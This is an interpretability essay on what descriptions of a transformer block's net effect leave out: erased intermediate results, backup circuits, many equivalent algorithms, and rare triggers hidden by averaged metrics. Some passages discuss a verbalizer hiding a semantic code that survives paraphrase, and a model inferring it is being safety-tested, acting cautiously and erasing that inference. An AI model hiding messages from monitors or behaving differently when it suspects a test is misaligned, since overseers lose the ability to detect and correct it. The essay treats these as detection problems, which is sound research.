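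Paraphrasing can't detect a code that lies in the meaning of the words. If a verbalizer always mentions Portuguese fishing villages when the text concerns Latin American textiles, the reconstructor can learn the connection, and the code will survive translation into French. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* suggests something similar as one possible reason why false descriptions reconstructed so well. Detecting such a code requires a reader who has not trained with the verbalizer and who must predict the block's output, or the result of a swap, from the ordinary meaning of the description.

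The same study found that reinforcement learning removes useless habits learned in the warm start. The researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." to the end of every sample description. The NLA stopped producing it within the first 12% of training, probably because descriptions had a length limit and the sentence took up space without adding information. False statements that carry some information don't waste space in this way.

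The other problem is that a model may guess from context. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, Llama could see the passage, so it might have predicted some activations without using the explanation. Giving it the explanation of a different feature would show how much it can guess. A verbalizer doesn't see the passage, but the vector may contain enough information about it to allow a guess. NLA descriptions sometimes quote the text word for word, although they are too short to reproduce all of it.

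One control is to change the vector and see whether the description changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a vector associated with being tested to Claude Opus 4.6's residual stream. In all six evaluations, the NLA's descriptions then mentioned testing more often, and they mentioned it less often when the researchers subtracted the vector instead. However, the model was writing new responses in these runs, so the text could have changed as well.

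With a block, the researcher can leave the sentence about Dallas unchanged, replace Texas with California in h_N, and give the verbalizer the new Δ. If the block now writes "Sacramento", a description based on Δ should change too, while a description that relies on the sentence would still mention Austin.

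## What does a description of the net effect leave out?

In a standard transformer, the layers after a block receive only its output, h_M. If two blocks produce the same h_M at every position, the rest of the model behaves identically, even if the blocks compute h_M in different ways. An exact account of h_M at every position therefore covers all of a block's influence on later layers, but it can leave out how the block computed that output.

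### What later layers receive

When a model generates text, its attention layers store vectors for earlier tokens, but the layers after the block store nothing that is missing from h_M. For each token, an attention layer stores keys, which it compares with the current position, and values, which it averages, and it computes both from the stream that reaches it. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that the stream at all positions after any given layer fully determines the next-token prediction. They also copied the stream from one text into a run on another, and at every layer the prediction then matched that of the copied text, with a KL divergence of zero. They checked the result in models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

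"Every position" has to include tokens that the model has not yet written. When a new token arrives, the block runs again, and its attention heads read keys and values that its layers stored at earlier positions. A result that one layer computes and another layer in the block erases can therefore still reach a later token and affect h_M there.

The net change Δ leaves out h_N, but later layers receive the sum h_N + Δ. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that earlier writes are still present in this sum but that later layers can no longer pick them out individually. In the earlier two-token example, adding (0, 8) to (3, 4) raised token B's normalized score to 0.97. Adding the same vector to (300, 4) would have raised the score only to 0.04.

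Looking at Δ at a single position leaves out even more. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small works out who receives something in a sentence. In "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". At the second "John", several early heads detect that the name has appeared before and record this in the stream. At the final position, heads in the eighth and ninth layers read this record and steer later heads away from "John", so that they copy "Mary".

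If a block covers the first seven layers, its Δ at the final position doesn't include this record, although the answer depends on it. When the researchers altered the position information in the early heads' output, the preference for "Mary" fell at least 88% as much as it did when they altered the heads that read the record.

### Models in which later layers bypass h_M

Some recent models give later layers other sources of information. In the smaller versions of Google's Gemma 4, many layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers to save memory. In Gemma 4 E2B, only the first 15 of 35 layers compute their own keys and values, according to the machine-learning author Raschka.

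If a block covers layers 11 to 20 of this model, layers 21 to 35 read h_20 at the current position, but they get information from earlier positions only through keys and values computed at layer 15 or before. A description of h_20 would miss that information. It would also include vectors at earlier positions that don't affect the current prediction, because later layers don't read them when computing it.

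These models also supply their layers with token-specific vectors from additional embedding tables, as Raschka explains, so a block's output depends on those vectors as well as on h_N.

Attention Residuals, a design used in the 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Kimi (2026) announced as Kimi K3, changes the stream itself. Each attention or MLP step t receives

h_t = Σ_i α_(t,i) o_i,

where o_i is the embedding or the write of an earlier step, and the weights α_(t,i) sum to one and can differ between tokens. In the full version of the design, a later step can retrieve a write that another layer had offset. If two layers write (3, 0, 0) and (−2, 1, 0), for example, a later step could give nearly all its weight to the first. It would then receive approximately (3, 0, 0), which neither Δ nor an ordinary h_M would reveal.

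Large models use a version that saves resources by storing only the sum of several layers' writes. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, Kimi K3 groups its 93 layers into eight such sums, so each step selects from at most nine sources, including the embedding. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that sums the writes of four layers at a time. If a block coincides with one of these groups, the stored sum is exactly the block's Δ, and later layers have no other access to what the group wrote. The net change is then more natural to describe than in a standard transformer.

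### Results that disappear inside the block

Even an exact account of h_M omits anything the block computed, used and then erased. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect such erasures. Information stays in the stream until a layer removes it, and space is scarce. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers typically contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

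Suppose a block computes that a conversation is probably a safety test, uses that result to favour a cautious answer, and then erases that result. The output contains the preference for caution but not the reason for it. The description "Given this conversation, the block favours a cautious answer" could be correct for every input without mentioning tests. The net function still depends on whether a conversation looks like a test, so a researcher could find the pattern by comparing conversations that do with ones that don't, but they would first have to suspect that tests matter.

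### Testing for missing parts

A description can also miss a second route to the same answer. Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy "Mary" to the output, and the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5% because backup heads copied it instead. An explanation that listed only the usual heads could match the intact model closely and still be incomplete.

This led Wang and colleagues to a formal criterion. Let M be the model, C the set of components in the explanation, and F the average logit difference between the right and wrong names. For every subset K of C, the difference

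|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. Here C∖K is the explanation without the components in K, and M∖K is the model without them. Removing a component means replacing its output with an average over similar sentences about three unrelated names. If K is empty, the criterion is an ordinary test of faithfulness.

Suppose a model has two routes, either of which is enough to score 1, and the explanation includes only the first. The explanation and the model both score 1. If the researcher removes the first route from both, the explanation scores 0 but the model still scores 1, which shows that the explanation left out a route.

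The explanation that Wang and colleagues tested had 26 heads and scored within 0.46 of the model's 3.56. Those heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of similar heads gave small differences between the explanation's score and the model's. A search for the largest difference found subsets where it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score.

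A simpler explanation without the backup heads came closer to the intact model's score, within 0.1, but random removals exposed its gaps much more easily. An explanation can therefore score better on faithfulness while being less complete.

The description "This block maps a state to its capital" has no internal parts to remove, so a researcher can only keep the whole block or remove it. Keeping it gives the ordinary faithfulness test. If the block is removed from both the model and the description, later layers receive the block's input, h_N, in both cases, so the two agree even if the description is wrong.

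The criterion is still useful at the block's edges. A researcher can remove "Texas" from h_N and check whether the block stops favouring "Austin", as the description predicts. If the block still favours "Austin", the description omits another input, perhaps "Dallas". But if two routes inside the block both start from "Texas", a researcher can find the second only by removing something inside the block.

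### Sets of neurons that can replace each other

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested a model's neurons on questions that required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activations they had when the model answered only the first step. This often made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then repeated the test with all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

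| Model | Questions | Changed by all 12 neurons | Smallest sufficient subset | Changed by either of two separate subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1–6 neurons | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1–8 neurons | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1–7 neurons | 7 |

Twelve random neurons never changed the preference. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This was more common when the model had been less confident in its answer.

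The neurons' effects were mostly additive, so these subsets may be parts of one larger sum, each large enough to change the answer, rather than separate lines of reasoning. Activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, which suggests that some of the effect was general disruption. Still, the results show that finding one sufficient set of neurons does not rule out others.

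### Different algorithms with the same behaviour

The steps themselves may also be ambiguous. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation meets the usual standards of interpretability research. They used networks small enough that they could check nearly every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

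Several algorithms can compute the XOR of two bits. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the second is 1 and the first is 0.

The researchers searched for explanations in two ways:

- They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each one as logic gates, and found about 536 per subnetwork, or more than 45,000 in all.
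- They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's steps should. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 perfect matches between them.

In other networks, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first method, and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

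The totals overstate how many different algorithms there are, because many explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons. The first method also accepts a subnetwork that works alone even if the full network also relies on other parts. Wang and colleagues' criterion would probably reject many of these subnetworks. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards that require a causal justification for leaving out a component.

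All of these explanations give the same net function, which for XOR is a table with four rows. Describing only the net function avoids the ambiguity because it requires no claim about the steps. For a real block, the net function is uncertain because no one can test every input, but describing it still requires a smaller claim than describing the full mechanism.

Later studies examined how much of this ambiguity reflects real differences in computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one copying task, using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits contained different connections, but circuits found with tokens of one frequency generally also helped with tokens of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.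 The same tests did detect a difference in small models trained to use two distinct rules. Much of the apparent variety can therefore come from the search procedure.

In other cases, the algorithms differ. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sort the list and inspect the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each design, all at least 96% accurate, so one description of the net effect fits them all fairly well.

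The designs' internal vectors still distinguished them. On a scale where 1 means the vectors cannot distinguish two designs, the average was 0.43 between pairs of sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. The order of steps leaves evidence inside the network that a comparison of inputs and outputs would miss.

A coarser description can sometimes hold across more networks than a detailed one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, can share an overall algorithm even though their circuits differ. If the same is true of blocks in language models, a description with a few intermediate steps may be a good compromise between stating only the net function and listing neurons.

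### Why a small unexplained part can matter

Even an exact description of h_M would have the omissions discussed so far. Real descriptions and surrogates also have errors, and FVE can make an important error look negligible because it averages over tokens.

Suppose a block's ordinary changes have a variance of 1. On one token in 10,000, the block also writes a vector of length 5 in a direction it otherwise never uses, and this vector triggers unusual behaviour. The vector adds only 25/10,000 = 0.0025 to the variance, so a surrogate that omits it but reproduces everything else perfectly has an FVE of about 0.9975. By the same arithmetic, a surrogate with an FVE of 0.8 could be missing about 100 such behaviours.

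Average KL divergence has the same weakness. If the missing vector causes a divergence of 5 on the affected tokens, the average rises by only 0.0005.

Checking the largest errors is more informative, since the squared error in this example is 25 on the affected tokens and zero elsewhere. But this works only if the test texts contain the trigger. If the trigger occurs independently at each token, a sample of 10,000 tokens has a 37% chance of missing it. Researchers looking for rare behaviour therefore need both a large ordinary sample and texts chosen to provoke the behaviour.

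An unexplained part can also matter on ordinary inputs, and its size is a poor guide to its importance. Similarly, the J-lens directions mattered far more than their small share of the variance suggested. *SLASH the Sink* (2026) gives a less direct example, in which an approximation of attention treats part of the attention weight as noise. In Qwen3-8B, this part was about 19% of the total on one task, and removing it lowered the score from 0.905 to 0.838. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 11%, and removing it raised the score slightly, from 0.680 to 0.686.

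### When the omissions matter

An exact net function is enough for prediction. When the description is only approximate, knowing the steps inside the block can show where to look for mistakes. Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated "Mary" too. The model then preferred "John" in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

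Editing a model usually requires more detail than the net effect. To stop a block from adding a certain vector, a researcher can simply subtract that vector from h_M. But changing one step of the computation requires knowing where it happens and whether another path through the model would restore the old answer. The edit may also work on fewer questions than expected. Yavuz found groups of neurons that had similar effects when the same question was reworded, but much weaker effects on other two-step questions.

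These omissions matter most when a researcher is looking for hidden reasoning, because the intermediate result is what the researcher wants to find. A description of the net effect could be accurate and still leave out that the model had inferred it was being tested. The risk grows with the length of the block, since a longer block can contain both the layers that make the inference and the layers that erase it. If a record of the inference is still present in h_M, a good description of the output could include it.

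### Splitting the block

A researcher can recover some of the missing steps by cutting the block in two and describing each half. If the first half turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and the second turns "Texas" into "Austin", the stream at the cut contains the intermediate result, "Texas", even if the second half erases it.

The cut also helps the researcher find parallel routes. The researcher can replace "Texas" with "California" at the cut and run the second half. If the block still partly favours "Austin", the second half probably has another source for the answer, such as a direct association with "Dallas". Wang and colleagues' criterion also becomes stricter, because the researcher can remove either half separately and compare the description with the model each time.

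Comparing the changes made by the two halves can suggest where a cut would be useful. If they are Δ₁ and Δ₂, then

|Δ|² = |Δ₁|² + |Δ₂|² + 2Δ₁·Δ₂.

A strongly negative Δ₁·Δ₂ means the second half reversed part of what the first half wrote. In the two-layer example from the beginning, it is −6. Larger writes can hide a small erasure, so a value near zero does not rule one out.

If the description of one half still seems to leave something out, the researcher can split that half again. Five rounds of halving can narrow a 32-layer block to one layer, provided each round shows which half to pursue. Splitting every part would produce the long list of single-layer descriptions that block-level methods are meant to avoid.

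Cutting a network in two shows its state at the cut but does not establish how each half works. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and separated its last few layers from the rest. Although that final part had only three neurons in each hidden layer, they found 3,209 circuits in it that reproduced its output.
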